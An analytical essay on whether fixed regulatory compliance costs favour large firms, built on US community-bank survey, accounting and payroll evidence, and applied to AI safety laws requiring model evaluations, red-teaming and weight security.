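# Economies of scale in compliance costs: evidence from banks and its bearing on AI safety rules

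## Fixed compliance costs and why they can favour large firms

Compliance costs are what a firm spends to meet a rule, in staff time, computer systems, outside advice and delay. Economies of scale in compliance exist when these costs take a smaller share of a firm's spending as the firm grows. The usual cause is that part of the cost is the same for every firm, and a large firm can spread it over more business. A safety rule that costs every firm the same sum may therefore favour large firms. Economists have studied this question in US banking since at least the early 1990s. It is newer in artificial intelligence because governments have only recently begun to require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft.

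*Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, from the think tank R Street, argues that compliance creates fixed costs, that these affect entrants differently from established firms, and that large companies calling for AI regulation may understand this well. The mechanism is real, but how much it matters is harder to say and may differ between a small-town bank and a company that trains AI models.

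### The banks, the AI developers and their rules

A community bank is a small bank with a local business of deposits and loans, but there is no agreed size limit. Much of the research draws the line at $10 billion in assets (mostly the loans and securities a bank holds). When *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) compared the definitions in use, the Federal Reserve also used $10 billion, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used about $1 billion. In 2025 the OCC announced a community bank group for institutions with up to $30 billion, and a rule in the Federal Register (2026) uses the same figure. For its research, the deposit insurer, the FDIC (2025), defines community banks by what they do and where, but waives those tests below a size limit that reached $2.30 billion in 2025. These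 differences matter because a finding about "community banks" could concern a bank with $100 million in assets or one with $10 billion, which at the end of 2014 had on average 25 and 1,173 employees respectively.

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis that began in 2007. The act added rules for banks in general and stricter ones for banks above set asset sizes. One general rule requires mortgage lenders to verify that borrowers can repay, so banks have to train staff and may spend longer on each application. Critics called the new regime "one-size-fits-all". The Congressional Research Service reviewed 14 major rules issued under Dodd-Frank and the Basel accords (international standards for bank capital) and found that 13 either exempted small banks or gave them easier terms. It also warned against relying on that count, because an exemption may apply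 to only a minor part of a rule. Regulators have continued to adjust the terms. The Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced that more community banks would qualify for examinations every 18 months.

For AI, the relevant duties are evaluations, red-teaming and protecting model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for weaknesses, often for inputs that make a model misbehave. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine what it produces. Anyone who copies them has the model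 without paying to train it, which is why RAND, a US research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

All three duties now appear in law. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through documented adversarial testing (red-teaming). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework that covers outside assessment of catastrophic risks and the security of unreleased weights.

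### Fixed, variable and stepwise costs

A fixed cost does not change with the size of the firm or its output. When a new rule is issued, someone at the bank has to read it and rewrite the procedures manual, and the rule is the same length whether the bank has one branch or a thousand. A fixed cost can be a single expense, such as new software, or an annual one, such as a compliance officer's salary.

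Elliehausen and Lowrey (1997), in *The cost of implementing consumer financial regulations*, studied what banks spent to adapt to the Truth in Savings Act, a law on how banks disclose the terms of deposit accounts. They found that the start-up cost did not depend on how much a bank had to change. Even banks that were already close to the new standard had to pay it, presumably because a bank must study the rule and check its own practices to learn that it needs to change little. If other rules work the same way, a rule aimed at a few offenders imposes start-up costs on the whole industry, and frequent small revisions cost more than rare large ones.

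Variable costs rise with the volume of business. A lender checks each borrower's income separately, so twice the mortgages means roughly twice the checking.

Stepwise costs stay level over a range and then jump, typically because people come in whole units. One compliance officer may be enough until the bank has doubled in size, at which point it needs two. For the smallest firms a step is as good as a fixed cost, since they cannot easily go below the first one. On the staffing averages above, one extra hire adds 4 percent to the headcount of a bank with $100 million in assets and less than a tenth of 1 percent at $10 billion. (A part-time hire or an outside consultant makes the step lower, though it does not remove it.)

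Most real duties combine fixed and variable costs. The Congressional Research Service cites figures from the FDIC's inspector general showing that bank examinations in 2011 averaged 335 hours at banks with less than $50 million in assets and 850 hours at banks with $500 million to $1 billion. The larger banks had at least ten times the assets, but their examinations took only about two and a half times as long. Examination hours are only a proxy for the bank's own spending, but one would expect this pattern if compliance involved a large fixed cost plus a variable one.

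### How the cost share falls with size

Let q be a firm's spending, F the fixed cost of complying, and v the variable compliance cost for each dollar of spending. The firm then pays F + vq in dollars. Dividing by q gives the cost share:

s(q) = F/q + v

For banks, q is usually noninterest expense, which covers operating costs such as salaries, premises and data processing but excludes the interest the bank pays. A cost share means little unless the reader knows its base, because the same dollar amount is a different percentage of payroll, revenue or profit.

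The figures below are invented. They assume a fixed cost of $300,000 a year and a variable cost of 3 percent.

| Noninterest expense (q) | Fixed part (F/q) | Variable part (v) | Cost share (s) | Compliance cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 10% | 3% | 13% | $390,000 |
| $30 million | 1% | 3% | 4% | $1.2 million |
| $300 million | 0.1% | 3% | 3.1% | $9.3 million |

The largest bank pays far more for compliance in dollars, but a far smaller share of its spending. Nearly all of the drop in share comes early. The share falls by 9.9 percentage points as spending rises from $3 million to $300 million, and 9 of those points come by $30 million. Each doubling of q halves F/q, so each saves half as many percentage points as the one before. The fixed and variable parts are equal where q = F/v, which is $10 million in this example. Growth lowers the share substantially for banks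 well below that size but very little for banks well above it. The bank spending $300 million could triple in size and lower its share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

So a fixed compliance cost mostly puts very small firms at a disadvantage to moderately small ones, and does little to explain why a giant should beat a firm that is merely large. Judging a claim that a rule favours "big firms" requires knowing how large the firms in question are relative to F/v.

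Surveyed banks show a similar slope, with compliance costs falling from 8.7 percent of noninterest expense at the smallest community banks to 2.9 percent at the largest in the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016). But the formula assumes that F and v are the same for every firm, and lawmakers often make them differ. An exemption for small firms lowers their F and can make the cost share rise with size. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic found in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2024) that, across all US industries, compliance takes its largest share of the wage bill at firms with around 500 employees, and a lower share at smaller and larger firms. They attribute this to fixed costs combined with lighter rules for small businesses. Closer supervision can also raise v for the largest firms, such as large banks with full-time on-site examiners.

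### When a higher share changes the market

A higher cost share does not by itself show competitive harm. In the textbook case, a fixed cost, unlike a variable one, does not change what it costs a bank to make one more loan, so a bank that stays in business has no reason to raise its rates or lend less because of it. A fixed cost instead affects decisions about whether to start a firm, keep it going or sell it.

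An owner will keep a business open if its earnings before the fixed cost, F, are enough to cover F. A founder needs more, because the expected profits must also repay the capital and the cost of setting up. An owner may have reason to sell because a buyer that already pays F for its own business need not pay it again, which makes the target worth more to the buyer than to the owner. If two of the invented $3 million banks merge and drop one of the two $300,000 bills, they save 5 percent of their joint spending without becoming better at banking.

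In all three decisions the owner weighs F against profit, which the cost share doesn't measure. The Minneapolis Fed compared the two with a simple model of about 5,400 established banks with less than $1 billion in assets. It assumed that new regulation would force the banks to hire, and subtracted the pay of the new staff ($70,000 in rural areas, $90,000 in cities) from each bank's 2012 earnings. Among banks with less than $50 million in assets, adding half a person lowered the median return on assets by 0.14 percentage points and pushed a further 6 percent of the banks into loss. Adding two people lowered it by 0.45 percentage points and pushed a further 33 percent into loss.

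The hires are simulated and do not measure what any actual rule required. The model also leaves out tax, which overstates the damage, and ignores how banks might respond. Its most useful result is that thin profits can make a cost dangerous even when the rule does not fall more heavily on small firms. The smallest banks were noticeably less profitable to begin with, and they were still among the most likely to fall into loss when the modellers reversed the assumption and gave larger banks a disproportionate number of new hires.

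Compliance costs can be compared with the other disadvantages of being small, as well as with profit. In *Do big banks have lower operating costs?*, Kovner, Vickery and Zhou found that larger bank holding companies spend proportionally less on pay, information technology and corporate overhead. A small bank with a disadvantage in all of these areas may sell itself regardless of its compliance costs. Economies of scale in banking also seem to run out at a fairly small size. FDIC research on banks with less than $10 billion in assets found that the cost per dollar of lending was lowest at a loan portfolio of about $350 million in 2000 and about $800 million in 2006.

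In AI the other barriers are much higher. Frontier systems, the most capable ones, cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only five to ten US firms that make them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes concentration in the industry to the fixed costs of development and the advantages of large datasets and computing resources, apart from any effect of regulation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety law costs every developer $3 million. That is 0.3 percent of what a company spends on a $1 billion model, and it probably wouldn't affect the company's decisions. For a lab with only $10 million in total, the same cost is 30 percent of its money and could well force it to close.

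### What the argument has to establish

The argument that safety rules favour large firms therefore rests on four separate claims:

1. The cost of the duty has a fixed part.
2. Because of that part, the cost share falls with size over the range where real firms are.
3. The difference is large enough to change which firms enter, leave or merge.
4. In the case of AI, the duty applies to small labs.

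In *The Cost of Bank Regulation*, Elliehausen (1998) reviewed the studies then available and reported that statistical analyses had found scale economies in compliance for several regulations. He was more cautious about the effect on the market, saying that the resulting disadvantage *may* discourage new banks, encourage consolidation and inhibit competition. Others who make the argument often treat a falling cost share as proof of such effects. He also raised a possibility they usually omit, that a rule may discourage new financial services, whoever offers them, because a new service has few customers at first and so a high compliance cost per customer.

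It is much harder to show an effect on the number of firms, because other things change at the same time. Mergers account for most of the decline in US bank numbers since 1999, and a merger can be the rescue of a struggling bank or the purchase of a thriving one. The CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, considers regulation a significant contributor to the decline but "not the only culprit". For AI, the corresponding claim is mostly a prediction. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) says that high compliance costs might keep some firms that adapt other companies' models from entering the market, or force them to leave it. It also says that these firms might not comply, a possibility that the cost-share formula does not account for.

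The four claims don't address whether a rule is worth having. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes regulatory burden, which every rule imposes, from undue burden, which a rule imposes when its costs exceed its benefits or when it could achieve the same benefits at lower cost. A rule can favour large firms and still prevent more harm than it causes.

The argument that fixed compliance costs favour large labs may not apply if the law exempts small ones. AI safety laws generally set thresholds, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models maintains that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". However, a law can still affect the firms it exempts. Dodd-Frank's limits on debit card fees exempt card issuers with $10 billion or less in assets, but the Congressional Research Service thought competition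 might spread the lower fees to exempt banks too.

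## What banks say they spend on compliance

Banks' accounts list spending on salaries, computing and lawyers but not on compliance, so the simplest way to get a figure is to ask the bank. The state supervisors' association, CSBS, has surveyed community banks every year since 2014, and the St. Louis Fed and CSBS's chief economist have used the replies to compare banks of different sizes. The first survey came four years after the Dodd-Frank Act, so the replies cannot show what compliance cost before the act.

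### The St. Louis Fed's estimates

Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely, three economists at the St. Louis Fed, used the 2015 survey, which covered banks' operations in 2014. They kept 469 of the 974 replies, all from commercial banks that had less than $10 billion in assets, could be matched to their accounts and reported some compliance expense. The banks estimated their compliance spending on personnel, data processing, accounting and auditing, consulting, and legal services. The economists compared these amounts with each bank's noninterest expense.

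| Bank's assets | Number of banks | Average compliance cost | Share of noninterest expense | Of which personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 113 | $163,800 | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| $100–250 million | 154 | $268,500 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| $250–500 million | 121 | $483,600 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 45 | $764,200 | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| $1–10 billion | 36 | $1,843,500 | 2.9% | 1.8% |

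About half of the fall in the share comes between the first two groups, as one would expect from a fixed cost. Staff account for most of the spending and most of the fall. Legal costs, by contrast, stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of noninterest expense in every group.

The dollar figures limit how much of this pattern a fixed cost can explain. If every bank paid the same fixed cost, it could be no more than $163,800, which is the average total at the smallest banks and 9 percent of the average in the largest group. Dividing each group's average compliance cost by its average share of noninterest expense gives a rough noninterest expense of $18 million for banks with $500 million to $1 billion in assets, and $64 million for those above $1 billion. A fixed cost of $163,800 would be 0.9 percent of the first figure and 0.3 percent of the second, so it could account for at most about half of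 the 1.3-point difference between the two groups. Perhaps the rest arises because larger banks pay less per loan or per account to comply, do different business, or estimate their costs differently.

Larger banks might also spend proportionally less because they comply less well. To check this, the economists used confidential ratings in which examiners grade a bank's management, including how well it follows laws and regulations. The top grade went to 22 of the 113 banks in the smallest group and 16 of the 36 in the largest, so the group that spent proportionally less did not have worse grades.

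Among banks of similar size, higher spending did not consistently go with better ratings. Top-rated banks with less than $100 million in assets spent 6.8 percent of noninterest expense on compliance, while the others spent 9.1 percent. Above $500 million, the top-rated banks spent slightly more than the rest. These figures don't show that the money is wasted, because a small bank with a poor rating may be spending more after its examiners told it to fix something, and the rating covers much besides compliance.

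In 2018 the St. Louis Fed published a follow-up covering 2014 to 2016, with data from nearly 1,100 banks, according to the trade magazine Banking Exchange. According to CSBS's summary, *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, compliance costs averaged nearly 10 percent of noninterest expense at banks with less than $100 million in assets and just over 5 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion.

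Both figures are higher than in the 2016 article because that article covered only 2014, when costs were the lowest of the three years. Across banks of all sizes, the average was 5.5 percent in 2014, just over 8 percent in 2015 and 7.7 percent in 2016. CSBS thought that costs eased in 2016 because banks and regulators had adjusted to recent requirements, such as Dodd-Frank's mortgage rules, and because some data-processing spending had been a one-time start-up cost. That may be right, but it is less clear why the average rose by nearly half in 2015. Changes in which banks replied, or in how they made their estimates, could have contributed.

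The smallest banks reported three times the cost share of the largest community banks in 2014, but a little less than twice their share over the longer three-year period.

The follow-up estimated, without adding up actual bills, that compliance cost community banks a total of $5.4 billion in 2016, or 24 percent of their net income. According to the Missouri Division of Finance's *Federal Reserve Study*, the estimate for that state was made by multiplying the national survey percentage by the operating expenses of Missouri's community banks. If the national total was calculated the same way, an error of one percentage point in the survey average would change it by about $700 million.

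### Ten years of replies

*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (2025), by CSBS chief economist Siems, analysed the surveys from 2015 to 2024. Between 370 and 606 banks answered the compliance question each year. Siems sorted them by assets into four equal groups and compared the average reply in the smallest-bank group with that in the largest-bank group.

| Expense category | Compliance share, smallest quarter | Compliance share, largest quarter | Yearly gap in percentage points | Years significant at the 5% level |
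|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% | 3.8–8.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% | 5.7–10.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% | 5.8–17.0 | 9 of 10 |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% | 19.8–34.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% | 0.2–10.5 | 1 of 10 |

Each percentage is a share of one category of expense, not of the bank's whole budget, though it is easy to misread them that way. The bankers' trade group ICBA (2025) told its members that data-processing costs "consume 16.5%-22% of small banks' budgets", but Siems found that small banks attribute that share of their *data-processing* expense to compliance.

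Compliance can take a large share of one category of expense and still add little to a bank's total noninterest expense. In 2015 the smallest quarter of banks attributed 63.7 percent of their consulting expense to compliance. But in the St. Louis Fed's figures from the same survey, compliance consultants made up only 0.6 percent of noninterest expense at banks with less than $100 million in assets. This implies that these banks spent only about 1 percent of noninterest expense on consultants of any kind. In the 2025 survey, compliance took 13 percent of personnel expense, the lowest share of the five categories, but personnel made up about 60 percent of all compliance spending (CSBS 2025).

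Compliance's share of a spending category can also exaggerate the effect of size. A small bank might hire consultants only when a new rule forces it to, while a larger bank also hires them to plan branches and choose software. Compliance would then take up more of the small bank's consulting budget even if both banks spent the same fraction of their total budgets on compliance. The gap of about 30 percentage points in consulting is therefore weaker evidence of economies of scale than it looks. The personnel gap is smaller but more informative, since every bank needs staff for its ordinary business.

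Legal expense doesn't follow the pattern. The gap was statistically significant only in 2017, when the smallest banks reported 31.1 percent, well above their figure in any other year. In the other nine years it was between 0.2 and 3.6 points, which chance could easily produce. This fits the flat legal costs in the St. Louis Fed's figures. The two analyses draw on the same survey, however, so neither independently confirms the other.

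Banks needed at least $441 million in assets to be in the "largest" quarter in 2015 and $922 million in 2024, while the upper cutoff for the smallest quarter was between $116 million and $188 million. Siems was therefore comparing very small banks with somewhat larger community banks, the range in which a fixed cost matters most. The results don't show how a bank with $5 billion in assets compares with one that has $500 billion.

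The gap in personnel costs fell from 6.8 points in 2015 to 4.3 in 2024. Most of the change came from the larger banks, whose share rose from 5.6 to 9.6 percent. The cut-offs also rose, so the top quarter consisted of bigger banks in 2024 than in 2015, which makes the increase harder to explain by economies of scale.

### How reliable the replies are

Siems used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction, here a higher share at the smaller banks. When the difference lies in that direction, a one-tailed test gives half the p-value of the usual two-tailed test, making significance easier to reach. The choice hardly matters here, because 39 of the 40 yearly comparisons, excluding those for legal expense, remain significant at the 5 percent level when every p-value is doubled.

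A bigger problem is that Siems compared plain averages without controls, and the banks in his two groups differ in much more than size. Farm production loans were equal to between 50 and 79 percent of capital at the smallest banks, but only 10 to 24 percent at the largest. Commercial real estate loans were equal to 107 to 138 percent of capital at the smallest banks and 276 to 306 percent at the largest. The smallest banks also had more overdue loans. Some of the gap in compliance costs may come from these differences in business. The differences could also hide part of the gap, if lending on commercial property brings extra scrutiny that small farm lenders avoid. Siems says more research is needed to establish causes, and suggests studying rules that took effect at different times in different places.

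Between 9.0 and 12.4 percent of US commercial banks answered the compliance question in any year. The 2025 survey had 268 replies from 32 states, 62 of them from Texas. CSBS describes the respondents as a self-selected "convenience sample" and did not test whether they represent the industry. If bankers annoyed by regulation are more likely to reply, the reported costs will be too high. That bias would create a gap between small and large banks only if annoyance had a stronger effect on who replies among small banks.

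Ten years of similar results are also less than ten separate confirmations, because many banks probably answered more than once. Siems counted 1,671 replies in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 surveys, whereas the St. Louis Fed's follow-up drew on nearly 1,100 banks from the same three surveys. (The two may have screened the replies differently, so this is only an indication.)

Even a banker who tries to report compliance costs accurately may find it hard, because few employees at a small bank work only on compliance. Mark Packard of Central Bank in Provo, Utah, told CSBS that some costs are hard to track, such as the time customer service staff spend checking that customer identification forms are complete. His bank has four full-time employees and one part-time employee in compliance, and he left other staff's time out of his figures, though another bank might include it. If small banks rely more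 on shared staff than large banks do, the way they allocate that time could widen or narrow the reported cost gap between the two groups.

What bankers count as a cost of compliance is also unclear. In the 2025 survey, they attributed 27 percent of their compliance costs to "safety and soundness" rules, 25 percent to money laundering rules and 23 percent to consumer protection rules. A careful bank would check its borrowers and audit its books without being told to, so the cost that bankers attribute to a rule may be well above what they would save if the rule disappeared.

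Dahl, Meyer and Neely wrote that banks gave dollar amounts, but Siems, who used the same 2015 survey, says the survey question has always asked for percentages. If he is right, many of the replies are likely to be rounded guesses, and the dollar amounts in the St. Louis Fed's table must have been calculated from those percentages.

Bankers have a reason to report high compliance costs. CSBS says the survey results have been presented on Capitol Hill, and respondents may well hope that high figures will lead to lighter rules. The St. Louis Fed's economists warned that their results would be biased if small banks in particular had an incentive to exaggerate. Self-reported costs tend to exceed researchers' estimates from other data.

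CSBS has its own interest in the outcome. Its members supervise state-chartered banks, many of them small, and it argues for rules tailored to a bank's size. *Too Small to Scale*, by Siems and Nathan Ross, CSBS's vice president for policy, opens its account of the findings by referring to federal regulations "suffocating smaller institutions". The working paper recommends lighter documentation or longer examination cycles for low-risk banks, and tax credits or grants for small banks that buy compliance software. The figures may still be right, but CSBS's interest is a reason to want evidence from people who did not know they were contributing to a debate about regulation.

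### Whether the estimates follow bankers' opinions

CSBS also asks bankers about external risks, and their concern about regulation fell sharply between 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 survey, nearly 89 percent rated regulation an extremely or very important risk, putting it in a near tie for first place. In 2025, 75 percent did, and regulation ranked sixth, behind net interest margins (the difference between what a bank earns on loans and securities and what it pays for funds), deposit growth, economic conditions, the cost of technology and the cost of funds.

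Although bankers were less worried about regulation, CSBS found no substantial change in the shares of expense they attributed to compliance in 2025. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Cowen, said in American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern* that bankers were less worried because they expected the Trump administration's regulators to change the rules, though they had not yet seen dramatic changes.

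Bankers' estimates of compliance costs appear to track something other than their mood, though the evidence is modest. CSBS also polls bankers every quarter about what they expect from regulation, and publishes an indicator on which a reading below 100 means they expect a heavier burden. According to CSBS, this indicator stayed below 30 for 15 quarters in a row, from early 2021 to late 2024. If bankers inflated their cost estimates when they were most unhappy with regulators, the estimates should have peaked in those years. But the smallest banks in Siems's data attributed between 11.5 and 13.9 percent of personnel expense to compliance from 2021 to 2024, less than the 15.3 percent they reported in 2017 or the 15.5 percent in 2019. This comparison can't rule out exaggeration that stays the same from year to year.

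Community banks again ranked net interest margins and deposit growth as their top two external risks in CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), whose key findings mention neither regulation nor compliance costs. Optimism about lighter rules has faded somewhat since early 2025, when readings set records. The regulatory indicator was 122 in the first quarter of 2026 and fell again in the second, when CSBS (2026) said that conditions might not be easing as much as the previous quarter's poll had indicated.

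## What accounts, payrolls and behaviour at size thresholds show about bank costs

Researchers have also studied compliance costs without relying on bankers' opinions. They have used the accounts that banks file with regulators, the jobs on firms' payrolls, and the sizes that banks choose when extra duties begin at a certain size. These methods avoid the risk that bankers will exaggerate, but they also measure different things from the surveys, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the bankers were wrong.

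### Small banks' accounts after three laws

Banks' accounts don't list compliance costs separately, so researchers using them have to look for side effects, such as extra staff or lower profits.

In *The Effects of Regulatory Compliance for Small Banks Around Crisis-Based Regulation*, Cyree (2016) tested whether measures of profit, cost and productivity shifted after each of three laws, using data from 1991 to 2014 on banks with less than $5 billion in assets. He found little sign of a heavier burden after the FDIC Improvement Act of 1991, which tightened bank supervision. After the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which gave banks more duties against money laundering, small banks added employees and average pay was higher.

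The changes after Dodd-Frank were broader. Five of Cyree's six indicators moved in the direction he would expect from a heavier burden. Pretax profit fell relative to assets, banks made fewer loans per employee, and they spent less on technology and fixed assets. The number of employees grew faster, and salaries rose relative to assets.

We would expect to see these changes if small banks had hired people to deal with new rules. But after 2010 interest rates were also very low and the recovery from the financial crisis was slow, which could have reduced both profits and lending. Weak demand for loans alone would lower both profit and loans per employee, so the five indicators are not independent evidence. The fall in technology spending is especially hard to interpret. Cyree notes that a bank might cut its technology budget to pay for compliance staff, or raise it to automate the work, so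 he could have read a change in either direction as a sign of regulation.

The comparison between laws helps a little, since it shows that the indicators don't worsen after every banking law. But the data begin in 1991, the year Congress passed the first of the three laws, so there is almost no earlier period for comparison. And because all the banks were small, the results cannot show whether larger banks coped better.

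### Comparing banks above and below $10 billion

Dodd-Frank allows a cleaner comparison because some of its duties began only at $10 billion in assets. Banks above that size had to run annual stress tests (simulations of how they would fare in a severe recession), set up a risk committee with independent directors, report to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and accept the cap on debit card fees. If these duties were expensive, costs at banks above $10 billion should have risen relative to costs at smaller banks.

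Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, looked for such a rise among banks that had between $3 billion and $40 billion in assets when the act passed. They compared banks above and below $10 billion from 2003 to 2018, allowing for lasting differences between banks and for changes that affected all banks at once. They used nine measures, all relative to assets: the number of employees, salaries, total administrative expenses and six separate items, such as legal fees and data processing. None rose significantly at the banks above $10 billion, and communication expenses fell.

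They also compared banks just above the size threshold with banks just below it, using only those with $8.6 billion to $11.4 billion in assets. Auditing costs were slightly higher above the threshold, communication costs were slightly lower, and the other items showed no clear difference.

These results are weak evidence that the duties were cheap. Banks could avoid the duties by staying small, so the banks above the size threshold may be the ones that found them easiest to bear. Some burdens, such as a requirement to hold more capital, are not recorded as an expense. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out costs that would matter to a bank. The margin of error on salaries allows for an increase of about 0.12 percent of assets, or roughly 7 percent of the average bank's profit.

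### What an extra employee does to profit

The Minneapolis Fed's hiring model, by Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt, assumes a number of hires rather than estimating it from banks' accounts. One additional full-time employee lowers the return on assets by about 0.23 percentage points at the median bank with less than $50 million in assets. A salary of $70,000, for example, is 0.23 percent of assets at a bank with $30 million and less than 0.01 percent at a bank with $1 billion.

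The result depends on the assumed pay. The modellers expected regulatory specialists to be expensive, so they set pay near the top of what community banks paid. With pay of $42,000 in rural areas and $54,000 in cities, one hire lowers the median return by 0.13 percentage points.

In their main scenario, banks with less than $50 million in assets increase their staff by 10 percent and larger banks by proportionally less. The added cost makes 13 percent of the smallest banks unprofitable, and about 2 percent or less of each other size group. Feldman and his colleagues then put the lower earnings into a Federal Reserve model that predicts bank failures. For over half of the smallest banks, the chance of failing or becoming critically short of capital within two years rose by at least one percentage point, and for more than 30 percent it rose by more than five points. For 99.5 percent of community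 banks with more than $50 million in assets, it rose by less than one point.

Citing these figures as evidence that compliance weighs more heavily on small banks would be circular. The modellers assumed a heavier burden for small banks, partly because earlier research had found economies of scale in compliance.

The Minneapolis Fed had only limited evidence on how many people banks would have to hire. For example, the head of a $1.4 billion bank in Maryland told Congress that it had hired one more full-time employee to deal with new and changing rules, and put the total cost of the work at $275,000. That is about 0.02 percent of the bank's assets, a tenth of what a single hire costs the median bank in the smallest group relative to its assets. The simulated failures were a warning about what might happen. In a later Minneapolis Fed article, *The Value of Analytical Research on Community Banking*,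 Feldman reported that banks were not consolidating faster than expected.

### Measuring compliance from payrolls

A payroll shows which jobs a firm pays for, and some jobs involve more regulatory work than others. Trebbi and colleagues used this to estimate compliance costs for firms of every size in nearly all US industries, from 2002 to 2014. Their method has four steps:

1. They took 19,636 descriptions of work tasks from O*NET, a public database of US occupations, and searched them for words such as "regulation" and "statutes". After removing false matches by hand, such as "codes" in the sense of computer programs, they had 829 tasks related to regulation.
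2. They gave each of these tasks a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for tasks that only partly concern regulation.
3. They averaged the weights over all the tasks in each occupation, counting important tasks more. Compliance officers scored highest, with 34.3 percent of their work counted as regulatory.
4. They applied these percentages to pay data from a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, and added up the result for each firm.

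Suppose a firm pays $1 million in wages, including $80,000 to a compliance officer, and none of its other jobs involve regulation. The method counts 34.3 percent of the officer's pay, or $27,440, as compliance cost, which is 2.7 percent of the firm's wage bill. The average firm in the data had a share of 1.34 percent, or 3.33 percent under a broader definition that includes tax compliance.

The measure follows changes in the law fairly well. It rose sharply at credit card companies after Congress restricted card fees in 2009, but stayed flat at other lenders that do not take deposits. In oil and gas extraction, it fell after a 2005 law exempted the industry from some environmental rules, then rose when the government tightened rules after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

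### Why medium-sized firms have the highest share

The compliance share rises with firm size, peaks at about 500 employees and then falls. In the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2026, Trebbi and colleagues estimate that the share at these medium-sized firms is about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest.

The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* (2024) describes this as medium-sized firms having 47 percent more costs than small ones, but the figures compare costs as shares of the wage bill. In dollars, a firm with 500 employees exceeds a firm with five by far more than 47 percent, and a firm with 5,000 pays more still.

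Exemptions and fixed costs together can produce this shape. In an invented example, a set of rules exempts small firms and costs every other firm $150,000 a year. A firm with 10 employees and a wage bill of $500,000 is exempt and pays nothing. A firm with 500 employees and a wage bill of $25 million pays 0.6 percent of its wages, and one with 5,000 employees and a wage bill of $250 million pays 0.06 percent. The share rises as firms outgrow the exemption, then falls as they spread the fixed cost over a larger business. Real laws have many thresholds at different sizes, so the rise is gradual.

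The payroll data show signs of both causes. As firms grow from 50 to 5,000 employees, the share of their compliance spending that goes to specialists almost triples. This fits a fixed cost, since a firm needs a certain amount of regulatory work to keep a specialist busy. Firms with workplaces in several states also seem to concentrate compliance in a few of them.

Uneven enforcement could also explain the rising part of the curve. If inspectors rarely visit small firms, those firms may spend little on compliance even where the rules apply to everyone. To separate this effect from that of exemptions, Trebbi and colleagues examined how firms' spending on each regulatory task responded to changes in the hours of work that a federal agency's rules required of firms and in the number of staff the agency employed on regulation.

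Firms with about 500 employees spent a share of wages on compliance that was 0.57 percentage points higher than at the smallest firms. Tasks that responded more to the rules than to agency staffing accounted for 0.55 points of that gap, and for nearly all of the fall in the share between medium-sized and very large firms. Tasks that responded more to agency staffing took about the same share of wages at every size. The economists concluded that uneven enforcement plays no sizable role in these differences.

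That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how well the method sorts the tasks. Only 16 percent of tasks responded clearly more to enforcement. Another 35 percent fitted neither group, and the economists divided them equally between the two. Because the enforcement group had so few tasks, spending on it could vary less with size.

### Whether the inverted U applies to banks

The inverted U also appears within finance, which seems to contradict the surveys. Community banks range from a few dozen employees or fewer to more than 1,000, so the peak at 500 falls within their range. If the pattern held for banks, the smallest would have a lower compliance share than medium-sized ones, but the surveys show a higher share.

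Part of the explanation may be that "finance" covers much more than banking, including insurance agencies and brokers, some of which have only one or two employees and few regulatory duties. Even the smallest bank needs a charter and undergoes regular examinations, so it probably has fixed costs that a two-person insurance agency does not.

The payroll method may also miss some compliance work at small banks, because it gives an occupation the same regulatory percentage at every firm. A loan officer who handles compliance on the side at a small bank counts the same as one at a large bank who leaves it to specialists. Trebbi and colleagues checked for this using 14 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2014. Within the same occupation, medium-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms did, which suggests that the inverted U is real and perhaps understated. However,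 advertisements may omit duties that employees pick up later because nobody else is available.

The payroll measure leaves out work that firms buy from others. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists played this down because outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance. That figure comes from a 2006 survey by a securities industry association, and small banks seem to rely on outsiders more. In the St. Louis Fed's figures for 2014, consultants alone made up about 7 percent of compliance costs at banks with less than $100 million in assets. The measure also excludes the one-time cost of learning the rules and building a compliance system, which matters most to a new firm.

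For small banks, then, the surveys, despite their faults, are probably the better guide to how the share changes with size, because they cover these banks and count outside help. The payroll study is strong evidence, more broadly, that exemptions can outweigh fixed costs and leave the smallest firms with the lightest burden.

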